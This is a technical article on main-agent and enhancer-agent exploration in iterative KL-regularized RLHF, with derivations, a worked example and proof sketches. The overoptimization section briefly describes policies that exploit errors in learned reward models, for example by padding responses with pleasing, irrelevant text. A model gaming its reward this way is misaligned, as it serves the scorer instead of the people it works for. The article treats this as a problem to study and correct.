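# Main-agent and enhancer-agent exploration in iterative KL-regularized RLHF

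## Learning from comparisons while staying close to a starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In iterative RLHF, developers repeat a cycle in which the current model produces pairs of responses, raters mark the better one in each pair, and developers train the next model on all the judgements collected so far. Main-agent and enhancer-agent exploration is a proposal for choosing where the two responses in a pair come from. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes them from different policies. The main agent, which is the best model that the judgements so far support, supplies one response, and the enhancer supplies the other to make the comparison informative.

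OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for LLaMA-2. Human judgements are expensive at that scale, so it matters how much the model learns from each one.

### Prompts, policies and preferences

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response a, which is a string of tokens. Because the model samples its tokens, one prompt can lead to many responses. The theory therefore treats the model as a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on instruction data. Prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution d₀. The whole response counts as a single action, which makes this a contextual bandit problem, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning in which the right action depends on the situation.

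Raters compare responses rather than score them. The usual reason, given in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is that people struggle to give a response an accurate absolute score but find it easier to say which of two they prefer. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses a¹ and a², and a label y, which is 1 if the rater prefers a¹ and 0 otherwise.

The Bradley–Terry model connects these labels to a hidden quantity. It assumes that a true reward r⋆(x, a) exists and that

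P(a¹ preferred to a² | x) = σ(r⋆(x, a¹) − r⋆(x, a²)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Xiong and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so their labels are very noisy, and even the best possible response loses to the worst more than a quarter of the time.

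The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The model also puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, which rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may not capture the full complexity of human preference, but defend it as a useful approximation with a good record.

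### The objective and its random optimum

Reward alone makes a poor target. A policy that maximized a "safety reward" and nothing else, as Xiong and colleagues point out, would tend to avoid answering at all. Errors in a learned reward make things worse, since optimization finds them: the trained model pads its responses with pleasing, irrelevant words that happen to score well. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

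J(π) = E[r⋆(x, a)] − η · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))].

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely produces. The KL coefficient η, which many papers write as β, sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small η restrains π only weakly. Xiong and colleagues use η = 0.1 in the objective throughout their experiments.

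For any reward function r, the policy that maximizes this kind of objective has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

π_r(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is a rearrangement. At a given prompt, the reward-minus-penalty of any policy π equals η log Z(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π_r, so π_r wins, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly η times its divergence from π_r.

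For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. π₀ gives 90% probability to one with reward 0.8 and 10% to one with reward 1.0. At η = 1, the Gibbs policy raises the probability of the higher-reward response to only about 12%. At η = 0.1 the probability is 45%, and at η = 0.02 it is more than 99.9%.

The optimum is a distribution over responses rather than a single best answer. This follows from how the penalty behaves near zero probability. If a policy drops a response that π₀ can produce, restoring a small enough amount of its probability always raises the objective. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the effect in two dimensions, with π₀ as several separate clusters of points and a reward that increases to the right. When η is large, the clusters survive but tilt to the right. As η approaches zero, the policy moves far to the right and loses the structure of the original data. For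 a language model, that structure is the fluency and variety that the reward does not measure.

The formula is exact, but evaluating it directly is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The theory assumes an oracle that returns π_r for any r, and practical implementations approximate this oracle.

### Estimating the reward

The true reward is unknown, and the proofs need some structure to make it learnable. Xiong and colleagues assume that it is linear in known features:

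r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩.

The feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, θ is a list of d weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The features have norm (length) at most 1, and the weights satisfy ‖θ‖ ≤ B for a constant B. The true reward has weights θ⋆. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They describe φ as a pretrained model with its last layer removed, so that training learns only new last-layer weights. In practice, training a reward model usually changes the features too. Zhu and colleagues also derive an error bound for nonlinear reward functions, but part of that bound does not shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

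Given a set of comparisons, maximum likelihood picks the weights θ̂ that make the observed labels most probable. Write aʷ for the response the rater preferred and aˡ for the other. Then θ̂ maximizes, over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, the sum of

log σ(⟨θ, φ(x, aʷ) − φ(x, aˡ)⟩)

across the comparisons. Anyone who has run a logistic regression has done this: the inputs are feature differences, and the regression has no intercept.

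The older route from θ̂ to a policy is reinforcement learning against the estimated reward, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). It is hard to tune and holds four models in memory at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, known as DPO, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the derivation in steps. Solve the Gibbs formula for the reward, which gives r(x, a) = η log(π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + η log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term is the same for both and cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and π₀:

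−log σ(η log(π(aʷ|x)/π₀(aʷ|x)) − η log(π(aˡ|x)/π₀(aˡ|x))).

Minimizing the DPO loss over the comparisons fits the policy and an implied reward function in one stage of ordinary supervised training. Dong and colleagues note that, without optimization error, the result is the same policy that the two-stage method produces. DPO therefore changes the computation but not the statistical problem.

### Why a fixed dataset stops being enough

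That problem concerns the source of the comparisons. Raters judged responses from π₀, or from whichever other models produced the dataset, and optimization then moves the policy towards different kinds of responses. The estimated reward was accurate on the responses like those the raters judged, but it may be arbitrarily wrong on the new ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the consequence in a synthetic set-up. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the labels used to train a proxy reward model. The researchers then optimized a policy against the proxy and tracked its gold score, which rose at first and then fell as optimization moved the policy further from its start. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows d · (c₁ − c₂ log d), where c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants, and peaks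 where log d = c₁/c₂ − 1.

Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgements of win rate in place of a gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. It is less clear how far more data would push the peak outwards. The 2022 study varied the size of the preference dataset but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, identified no explicit law for its effect.

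Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that the KL divergence from the initial checkpoint can exceed 25 during PPO training. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained policy is around exp(25), or 70 billion, times more probable under that policy than under π₀. If most of its responses have a ratio like that, a dataset of several million samples from π₀ should contain practically none of them.

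Zhu and colleagues constructed a linear problem with four responses in which the policy that greedily maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the fixed sampling scheme collects. Their greedy policy has no KL penalty, and a pessimistic variant, which marks down rarely seen responses, succeeds on the same problem. Xiong and colleagues considered DPO with an infinite dataset from a fixed source policy. Minimizing the loss then fixes the relative probabilities of any two responses that the source can produce, but a policy can put arbitrary probability on the other responses and still achieve the minimum. A fixed dataset does suffice under certain coverage conditions, but these are hard to meet with long text responses.

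### The batch loop

The obvious remedy is to gather comparisons on the responses that newer policies actually produce. Xiong and colleagues formalize this as a loop of T rounds. It starts with an existing preference dataset, or with none, and round t runs as follows:

1. Refit the reward on all comparisons collected so far, and compute a pair of policies.
2. Draw m prompts from d₀, and for each prompt sample one response from each policy.
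3. Get one preference label per pair, add the m new comparisons to the data, and go on to round t + 1.

The method uses mT labels in total. The batch size and the reuse of old data both follow industrial practice. Anthropic collected fresh comparisons roughly every week. For LLaMA-2, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout while adding 1.4 million of its own. Projects with smaller budgets often get labels from a proxy reward model, a trained scorer that stands in for the human rater, as Dong and colleagues do.

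Anyone implementing the loop has to decide what the policy should stay close to. Xiong and colleagues use π₀ as the reference in every round. Some other iterative methods reset the reference to the policy from the previous round, which changes the objective. Each step is small, but the steps accumulate, and after enough of them the estimated reward dominates and little keeps the policy close to π₀.

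With batching, the developer chooses two policies before seeing any of a round's labels. All m pairs in that round come from these two policies, so a poor choice wastes the whole batch.

### What past comparisons leave undetermined

Choosing good comparisons requires a measure of how much a new one would add. In the linear model, the information a pair provides about θ⋆ depends only on its feature difference, z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²). If the two responses have identical features, z is zero, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and the label provides no information about θ⋆.

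Past comparisons accumulate in a matrix, the covariance of feature differences:

Σ = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over all past comparisons.

Each z zᵀ is a d-by-d matrix that records the direction and length of a difference. Adding λI, the identity matrix times a small positive number, keeps Σ invertible before much data has arrived. Σ depends on which pairs the raters saw, not on which response won, so a developer can work out how informative a pair would be before paying anyone to judge it.

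Suppose there are two features, the first measuring how detailed a response is and the second how openly it admits doubt. Raters have judged 99 pairs that differed by one unit in detail and were equal in candour, and only 3 pairs that differed by one unit in candour and were equal in detail. With λ = 1, Σ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight vectors θ that remain plausible after these 102 labels fill an ellipse around θ̂ that is five times as long along the candour axis as along the detail axis. The labels therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the weight on detail but a much rougher estimate of the weight on candour.

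The norm of z under the inverse covariance turns this picture into a number:

U(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

In the example, the uncertainty U is √(z₁²/100 + z₂²/4). A pair that differs by one unit in detail has U = 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in candour has U = 0.5. A pair that differs by 0.6 in detail and 0.8 in candour has U ≈ 0.40, nearly all of it from candour. One more comparison along the detail axis would lower the uncertainty there from 0.1 to 0.0995. One more along the candour axis would lower it from 0.5 to 0.447, a reduction about a hundred times as large.

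The full matrix is needed because counting how often each feature has varied doesn't show whether the features varied together. Suppose that in every past pair the more detailed response was also more candid, by the same amount. Even if both features varied often, the labels determine only the sum of their weights, so the value of trading detail for candour is as uncertain as if no data had been collected. The inverse of Σ accounts for this.

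The norm must also apply to differences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a difference of (0, 1), up to sign, so the weight on the first coordinate can never be learned from them, and the uncertainty of either response alone can grow without limit as λ shrinks. The uncertainty of the difference stays bounded. The first coordinate is the same for both responses, so it doesn't affect which is better.

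The link from U(z) to actual errors takes one inequality. The error in the estimated reward difference for a pair is |⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, z⟩|, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most U(z) times the length of θ̂ − θ⋆ measured in Σ, that is, √((θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ⋆)). With probability at least 1 − δ, that length is no more than

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²),

where C is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + exp(−B) + exp(B)) is the slope of the logistic function at B. The number of comparisons does not appear in this bound. All the benefit of more data comes through U(z), so data that never reduce U(z) for the pairs that matter do not improve the guarantee for them. The constant γ can hurt: 1/γ is about 5 when B = 1 and about 150 when B = 5. When reward differences are large, raters nearly always choose the same way, and their labels carry little information about how large the difference is.

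We can use the same norm to compare policies. If φ(x, π) denotes the average features of the responses that π gives to prompt x, then the relative uncertainty of two policies π and π′ at x is U(φ(x, π) − φ(x, π′)). It measures how poorly past comparisons determine which policy earns more reward on that prompt.

A developer could sample both responses from the current best policy, which keeps the comparisons on the kind of text the model will produce. But the two responses then have the same average features, so the pairs are informative only through random differences between samples. Zhu and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a purely exploratory scheme that searches for the pair with the largest U(z). That scheme ignores the reward and can use its labels to determine which of two bad responses is worse. Before collecting labels in each round, the developer needs a way to choose the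 two policies that supply the responses, somewhere between these extremes.

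## How the two policies are chosen in each round

Xiong and colleagues resolve this conflict by having the main agent only exploit the current reward estimate and the enhancer only explore, within a limit on how far it may move from the main agent. Their Algorithm 2 has two options for choosing the enhancer. Option I uses a fixed reference policy and relies on a starting dataset with good coverage. Option II computes a new enhancer in every round and does not need such a dataset.

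### The algorithm, line by line

The developer supplies a batch size m, a multiplier β for the uncertainty, any existing comparisons, and a class Π of candidate policies. Π contains the Gibbs policies for all weight vectors θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, so choosing a policy from Π amounts to choosing d numbers. With Option II, each round has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts x₁, …, x_m from d₀.
2. Fit the reward, by finding the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ on all comparisons collected so far.
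3. Compute the main agent π¹, which is the Gibbs policy for the weights θ̂.
4. Compute the enhancer π². Among the policies that stay close enough to the main agent, it is the one whose reward relative to the main agent's is most uncertain on these m prompts.
5. For each prompt, sample one response from π¹ and one from π², get a preference label, and add the comparison to the data.

After T rounds, the developer picks the best of the T main agents on a validation set. The enhancers are not candidates.

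The prompts come first because in step 4 the enhancer maximizes uncertainty on the exact prompts that raters are about to see. If the first round starts with no data, every weight vector fits equally well in step 2. Setting θ̂ = 0 is a natural convention in that case, and it makes the first main agent equal to π₀.

The final selection is necessary because the theoretical guarantee holds for at least one of the T rounds but doesn't identify which, so the last main agent may not be the best. Algorithm 2 doesn't specify how to validate the agents. Old comparisons can't be used directly to score a new policy's responses, so a developer needs either a trusted reward model or new judgements in addition to the mT training labels. Loss on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute. When Xiong and colleagues trained models with DPO, the model with the lowest validation loss typically did not get the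 highest score from the "gold" reward model used in place of human raters.

### Why the enhancer's own quality does not count

Let π⋆ be the policy that maximizes the true KL-regularized value J. The algorithm is designed to make J(π⋆) − J(π¹) small, and J(π²) does not appear in this target. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner takes one action at a time, so every exploratory action gives up some reward. RLHF needs two responses for each label anyway, so a developer can leave the exploring to the second response and never has to compromise the first. In practice, however, if the people who compare the responses are also users of a product, a bad second response makes the product worse for them, which the target does not measure.

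The unequal roles come from work on two-player reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues cite three papers on zero-sum Markov games, in which two players act simultaneously over several steps and one player's gain is the other's loss. A learner that controls both players but doesn't know how the game responds to their moves must, like the RLHF developer, choose a pair of policies that will produce useful experience.

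Earlier algorithms with proven guarantees computed the two policies together, as an equilibrium between an upper and a lower estimate of the value function. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, point out that this works only under a strong assumption that many practical applications violate. In each episode, their algorithm instead selects the value function most favourable to the main player among those consistent with past data, and derives the main player's policy from it. It then computes an exploiter, which is an approximate best response to that policy. When the two play each other, the exploiter's moves expose flaws in the main player's strategy, and the resulting data rule out some of the value functions. They took the idea of an exploiter from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. They measure performance only by how well the main player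 would do against the strongest possible opponent.

The other two papers study the same kind of game. *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee et al., 2021) gives algorithms for a learner that controls one player against an arbitrary opponent and for a learner that coordinates both players. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Xiong, Zhong et al., 2022) replaces the optimistic choice of a value function with posterior sampling, which draws a value function at random according to how plausible it is given the data.

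In the game algorithm, the exploiter tries to lower the main player's score. RLHF keeps the division of labour between two agents, but its enhancer looks for responses whose reward difference from the main agent's is poorly determined by past comparisons, whether they win or lose. Jin and colleagues build optimism into the main player, which uses the most favourable estimate that the data allow. Algorithm 2 moves the optimism to the enhancer, which does all the deliberate exploration, while the main agent uses the plain maximum-likelihood estimate. The game algorithm can also stop as soon as its upper and lower estimates of the main player's value are close enough, whereas Algorithm 2 has no such test and relies on the validation set.

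### The enhancer's objective and the confidence set

The relative uncertainty U(x, π′) of a candidate policy π′ and the main agent π¹ at prompt x is the norm U(z) of the difference z = φ(x, π′) − φ(x, π¹).

The enhancer π² is the policy π′ that maximizes

U(x₁, π′) + … + U(x_m, π′)

over a confidence set Πₜ. This set contains every policy π′ in Π for which

η · [the sum of KL(π′(·|xᵢ) ‖ π¹(·|xᵢ)) over the m prompts] ≤ β · [the sum of U(xᵢ, π′) over the m prompts].

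The left side of the constraint is the penalty for moving away from the main agent, and the right side is the information gained by moving. Xiong and colleagues explain that a policy qualifies if the information its comparisons could provide justifies the distance.

The two sides are comparable because both are amounts of reward. By the identity behind the Gibbs formula, any policy's estimated value is lower than the main agent's by exactly η times its divergence from the main agent. The left side is therefore the estimated loss in value from using the candidate instead of the main agent. β is large enough that, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference between the two policies is at most β · U, so the right side is a bound on this error. A policy therefore belongs to Πₜ if it might still be as good as the main agent, on average over the batch, despite its lower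 estimated value. The guarantee for Option II depends on the optimal policy π⋆ being in Πₜ, which holds with high probability.

The main agent always belongs to the set, because its KL divergence from itself and its relative uncertainty are both zero, and the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0. Πₜ is therefore never empty, and the enhancer always exists. The set nearly always contains many other policies too. For a small move away from the main agent, the uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the KL divergence grows with its square. Small enough moves therefore qualify in any direction that changes the average features. Larger moves fail the condition if the divergence exceeds the uncertainty term, so moves can be larger in directions that past comparisons have left uncertain.

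β and η control how far the enhancer can go. β multiplies the uncertainty of every candidate equally, so it has no effect on how the objective ranks them, but a larger β admits more policies to the set. A smaller η makes distance cheaper, though it also changes the main agent from which the algorithm measures that distance.

The limit also bounds how much worse the enhancer can be than the main agent. The enhancer's true value can be below the main agent's by at most the estimated loss plus the possible error. The estimated loss is no larger than the possible error, so the gap is at most 2β · U averaged over the batch. As the data reduce the uncertainty, the enhancer's value has to approach the main agent's. Xiong and colleagues say they impose the limit for this reason, because they want the enhancer to converge to π⋆ too. In an appendix, they use the same argument to bound the average performance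 of both policies for settings where the second response also counts.

Anyone implementing these formulas should watch three details in how the paper states them:

- Algorithm 2 sets the average KL divergence over prompts against a sum of uncertainties over m prompts. Read literally, this makes the limit m times looser and, for a batch of thousands, close to no limit at all. The paper's lemma about the confidence set uses sums on both sides, as above.
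- The matrix Σ in Algorithm 2 is λI plus the sum of past z zᵀ divided by m. For the same data, and with λ rescaled to match, this makes every uncertainty √m times larger. The theory makes β proportional to 1/√m, which cancels the change. Someone who uses the undivided sum with the paper's β will make the confidence set too small.
- The sum in Σ runs over the pairs from earlier rounds and leaves out the starting dataset, although the reward fit uses it. A developer who has such a dataset would want to include its pairs, since otherwise the enhancer may spend labels on differences that the raters have already settled.

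Because Σ stays fixed until the round ends, the objective values a second pair that tests the same uncertain direction as much as the first. If candour is the most uncertain feature, the enhancer may use all m prompts to test it, even though later labels add less than the first ones. The algorithm can switch to another direction only in the next round.

### An example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt and a batch of one. Response A is detailed, response B is candid and response C is neither, so their features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). As before, there are 99 past comparisons on detail and 3 on candour, so the diagonal entries of Σ are 100 and 4. Let π₀ be uniform over the three responses, with η = 0.5, β = 1 and estimated weights θ̂ = (0.5, 0.1).

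The estimated rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Dividing by η and taking exponentials gives 2.718, 1.221 and 1, which sum to 4.940. The main agent therefore assigns A, B and C the probabilities 0.550, 0.247 and 0.202.

Each candidate for the enhancer is the Gibbs policy for a different set of weights. For weights (0.5, 0.9), the probabilities are 0.278, 0.619 and 0.102. In this example, the first average feature is the probability of A and the second is the probability of B. These averages differ from the main agent's by z = (−0.272, 0.372), so the uncertainty is √(0.272²/100 + 0.372²/4) = 0.188. The KL divergence from the main agent is 0.309, and the penalty is half of that, 0.155. The same calculation for two other candidates gives the following figures.

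| Weights | Probabilities of A, B, C | Uncertainty (β · U) | Cost (η · KL) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1), the main agent | 0.550, 0.247, 0.202 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.278, 0.619, 0.102 | 0.188 | 0.155 | Yes |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.047, 0.936, 0.017 | 0.348 | 0.545 | No |
| (1.3, 0.1) | 0.858, 0.078, 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.109 | No |

The policy for (0.5, 0.9) more than doubles the probability of the candid response. It is an estimated 0.155 worse than the main agent, but with three comparisons on candour, that estimate could be off by as much as 0.188. The policy could therefore be up to 0.033 better than the main agent, so it qualifies.

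The policy for (0.5, 2) moves in the same direction and would be more informative, because its uncertainty is nearly twice as large. But its estimated loss is also larger, at 0.545, and even with the most favourable error it would be 0.197 worse than the main agent. An enhancer that maximized uncertainty without the limit would choose this policy and use labels on it, although the data already show that it is inferior.

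The policy for (1.3, 0.1) puts more weight on detail, which the raters have judged 99 times. It is closer to the main agent than the first candidate is (0.109 against 0.155), but it still fails because moving to it would provide so little information. Membership in the confidence set therefore depends on more than KL distance. About 88% of this candidate's squared uncertainty comes from candour, because raising the probability of A lowers the probability of B.

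For small changes in the weights, the uncertainty is much larger than the KL term, as expected from the general argument. Raising the weight on candour from 0.1 to 0.2 gives an uncertainty of 0.020 and a KL term of 0.002. If B, the bound on the weights, is large enough not to matter, the enhancer chosen is the policy for weights of about (0.47, 1.07), which gives the candid response a probability of 71%. Both sides of the constraint are then about 0.23, so the search stops where it reaches the constraint.

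The set also includes policies that would not be optimal for any plausible reward. With β = 1, the plausible weights on candour, given the data, run from −0.4 to 0.6, but policies built for weights above 1 also qualify. A policy qualifies as long as the data have not ruled out that it is as good as the main agent.

### Compared with two samples from the main agent

The simplest alternative is to draw both responses from the main agent and rely on random differences between samples. In the example, two such samples differ in candour 37% of the time and are identical 40% of the time. If the second response comes from the enhancer, using the policy for (0.5, 0.9), the pair is identical 33% of the time and differs in candour 56% of the time, which is only about one and a half times as often as without the enhancer.

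The gap is much larger when the KL restraint is weak. If η is 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, and everything else stays the same, the main agent picks A 97.6% of the time and B 1.8% of the time. Two samples from it differ in candour in 3.5% of pairs. If the true weight on candour were 0.6, which the data do not rule out, B would be the best of the three responses, and the developer would pay for dozens of labels to get a few that give evidence about that weight.

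The lower η also reduces the penalty for distance. The policy for (0.5, 2), which did not qualify before, now does, because its uncertainty of 0.501 exceeds its penalty of 0.402. It produces B almost every time, so about 98% of its pairs with the main agent would test candour. An exploring enhancer is therefore most useful when the main agent has concentrated on a few kinds of response but the data have not ruled out others, and less useful when the main agent's responses already vary a good deal.

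These figures are for three responses and two known features. Two samples from a language model can be nearly identical in the features that matter for reward, even though their wording almost always differs, and labeling such a pair wastes a label just as labeling an identical pair does.

### What a language model makes impossible to compute exactly

Drawing prompts, sampling responses and collecting labels work for a language model as the algorithm describes, but steps 2 to 4 are difficult.

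With fixed features, standard software can fit the reward as accurately as needed. When training also changes the features, fitting the reward becomes ordinary neural network training, which is not guaranteed to find the maximum of the likelihood.

PPO and DPO can only approximate the main agent's Gibbs policy, and the error carries over to everything that depends on the main agent, including the distance from it. With DPO, the developer also lacks the feature map φ needed to build Σ for the enhancer, because DPO trains no separate reward model.

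A developer can estimate the KL divergence in the enhancer's constraint by sampling responses from the candidate policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the candidate and the main agent. The uncertainty is harder to estimate. It depends on the features φ(x, π′), which are averaged over all possible responses and so also need sampling, but the sampling errors don't cancel when the norm is taken. If a developer estimates the features of two identical policies from a few samples each, the estimates will differ by chance and the norm of their difference will be positive, which can make a policy look informative when it isn't.

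The uncertainty is harder to compute because, as Xiong and colleagues note, it has no closed form for a neural network. Developers instead estimate it with heuristics such as the disagreement among several reward models.

Even with a good estimate of U, step 4 requires a search over policies. A fine grid can cover the two weights in the example, but it is impractical with thousands of features. Gradient methods may stop at a local maximum, because maximizing a norm is not a concave problem. Each candidate is also a Gibbs policy, so a literal search would require training a new language model for every weight vector. The earlier game-theoretic algorithm that this method builds on has the same weakness, and Jin and colleagues describe it as sample-efficient but not computationally efficient.

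In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues replace the search with variants of the main agent that are easy to produce, such as one that returns the best of several of the main agent's samples. These variants approximate the principle of using a second policy that differs from the main agent at a moderate KL distance.

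## What the design guarantees when rewards are linear

If the features are known and every optimization is exact, the algorithm provably reaches a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons, even when it starts with no data. This is Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues, and it covers Option II, the version with an exploring enhancer. To get within roughly ε of the best possible value, the developer collects

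m = d/(γ²ε²)

comparisons in each round and runs about d log d rounds. Here d is the number of features and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the weight bound B. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, at least one round then has a main agent π¹ that satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π¹) ≲ ε − η · E[KL(π⋆(·|x) ‖ π¹(·|x))],

where ≲ means "at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors". The total number of comparisons is Õ(d²/(γ²ε²)), and the tilde again hides logarithms.

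The KL term on the right makes this stronger than a bound on value alone. By the identity behind the Gibbs formula, J(π⋆) − J(π¹) equals η times the average of KL(π¹ ‖ π⋆). Moving the KL term to the left side then shows that the average divergences in the two directions sum to at most about ε/η. The main agent therefore doesn't often give responses that π⋆ almost never gives, or rarely give responses that π⋆ gives often. When ε and η are both 0.1, the sum is at most about 1, and a smaller η loosens this limit.

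The proof has five steps. As before, the formulas below use the undivided matrix Σ, so λ is m times the paper's value and β is √m times the paper's value.

### From lost value to reward error

Write Ĵ for the objective with the estimated reward in place of the true one. J and Ĵ charge the same KL penalty, so they differ only in the reward, and

J(π⋆) − J(π¹) = E[⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, φ(x, π¹) − φ(x, π⋆)⟩] + Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π¹).

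The main agent maximizes Ĵ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would imply only that the last difference is not positive. With the KL penalty, the difference equals −η · E[KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹)] by the Gibbs identity, which is the extra term in the theorem.

In the earlier example with three responses, the estimated weights on detail and candour were (0.5, 0.1), with η = 0.5. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.6). The optimal policy then gives the detailed, candid and plain responses probabilities of 0.386, 0.472 and 0.142, while the main agent gives them 0.550, 0.247 and 0.202. The main agent falls short of the optimum by 0.053, which is the reward error of 0.112 minus the KL term of 0.059.

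The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the reward error at each prompt by β · U(x, π⋆), where U(x, π⋆) is the relative uncertainty of the optimal policy and the main agent. In the example, β is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.113, so the bound is 0.113, just above the actual error. The confidence bound on θ̂ must hold in all T rounds at once, so the proof applies it with δ/T in place of δ, which adds a log T term inside the square root in β. With λ of order d log(T/δ)/(γ²B²), β is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ.

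### The enhancer stands in for the optimal policy

The developer can't compute U(x, π⋆) because π⋆ depends on the true weights, so the proof shows that the enhancer's uncertainty is at least as large.

It first has to show that π⋆ belongs to the confidence set Πₜ, the set of policies whose KL distance from the main agent is justified by their uncertainty. This is the paper's Lemma 4. Since π⋆ is optimal at every prompt, the main agent's shortfall at prompt xᵢ cannot be negative. The first two steps therefore give

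0 ≤ β · U(xᵢ, π⋆) − η · KL(π⋆(·|xᵢ) ‖ π¹(·|xᵢ)).

Summing this over the m prompts and moving the KL terms to the other side gives the condition for membership in Πₜ. In the example, the condition is 0.059 ≤ 0.113. The lemma holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

The enhancer π² maximizes total uncertainty over a set that contains π⋆, so

U(x₁, π⋆) + … + U(x_m, π⋆) ≤ U(x₁, π²) + … + U(x_m, π²).

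In the example, the enhancer's uncertainty was about 0.23, twice that of π⋆. The main agent's average shortfall is at most β times a quantity the developer can calculate, minus the KL term.

This inequality concerns the m prompts in the batch, whereas J averages over the whole prompt distribution. A standard concentration bound limits the difference. The paper's version of this bound omits a factor for the range of U, but the extra error is still of order ε when that factor is restored.

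### Why some round must have low uncertainty

Nothing so far prevents the enhancer's uncertainty from staying high for ever. The last step, the elliptical potential argument, rules this out with the determinant of Σ. The plausible weight vectors fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(Σ), so a growing determinant means a shrinking ellipsoid. One comparison with feature difference z changes the determinant by a simple factor:

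det(Σ + z zᵀ) = det(Σ) · (1 + U(z)²).

With 100 and 4 on the diagonal of Σ, the determinant is 400. A pair that differs by one unit in candour has U = 0.5 and raises the determinant to 500, while a pair that differs by one unit in detail has U = 0.1 and raises it only to 404.

A round of m comparisons multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + m · (the average of U²), when expected values replace the random sums. But the determinant cannot grow too fast. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so a difference has length at most 2, and each comparison adds at most 4 to the trace of Σ. For a given trace, the determinant is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal. After T rounds, the logarithm of the determinant has therefore grown by at most

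d · log(1 + 4mT/(λd)).

This limits the sum of T positive terms, one for each round, of the form log(1 + m · (the average of U²)). At least one term is no larger than the average term. If T is about equal to the expression above, the average term is at most about 1, so in the round with that smaller term, the enhancer's uncertainty is at most a constant divided by √m. Multiplying by β gives a shortfall of order √(d/(γ²m)), and the theorem's choice of m makes this equal to ε.

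Over successive rounds, the enhancer runs out of directions in which the reward is still very uncertain, while the batch size determines the accuracy ε.

Two smaller steps complete the proof. First, the enhancer maximizes uncertainty for average features, while the data contain differences between individual samples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of U² over sampled pairs is at least the square of U for the average difference, so random variation between samples can only add information. Second, the Σ built from actual samples differs from the expected Σ, but if λ is large enough, its inverse is at most three times the expected inverse, which loosens the bound by a factor of √3.

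### One comparison at a time

Theorem 4 of the paper covers the case m = 1, in which both policies change after every label. It bounds the regret, the sum over all T rounds of J(π⋆) − J(π¹). Up to logarithms the bound is

d√T/γ.

Each round's shortfall is at most β times the enhancer's uncertainty in that round. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the uncertainties over T rounds is at most √(T · S), where S is the sum of their squares. The determinant argument limits S to order d log T, and β contributes another factor of √d/γ.

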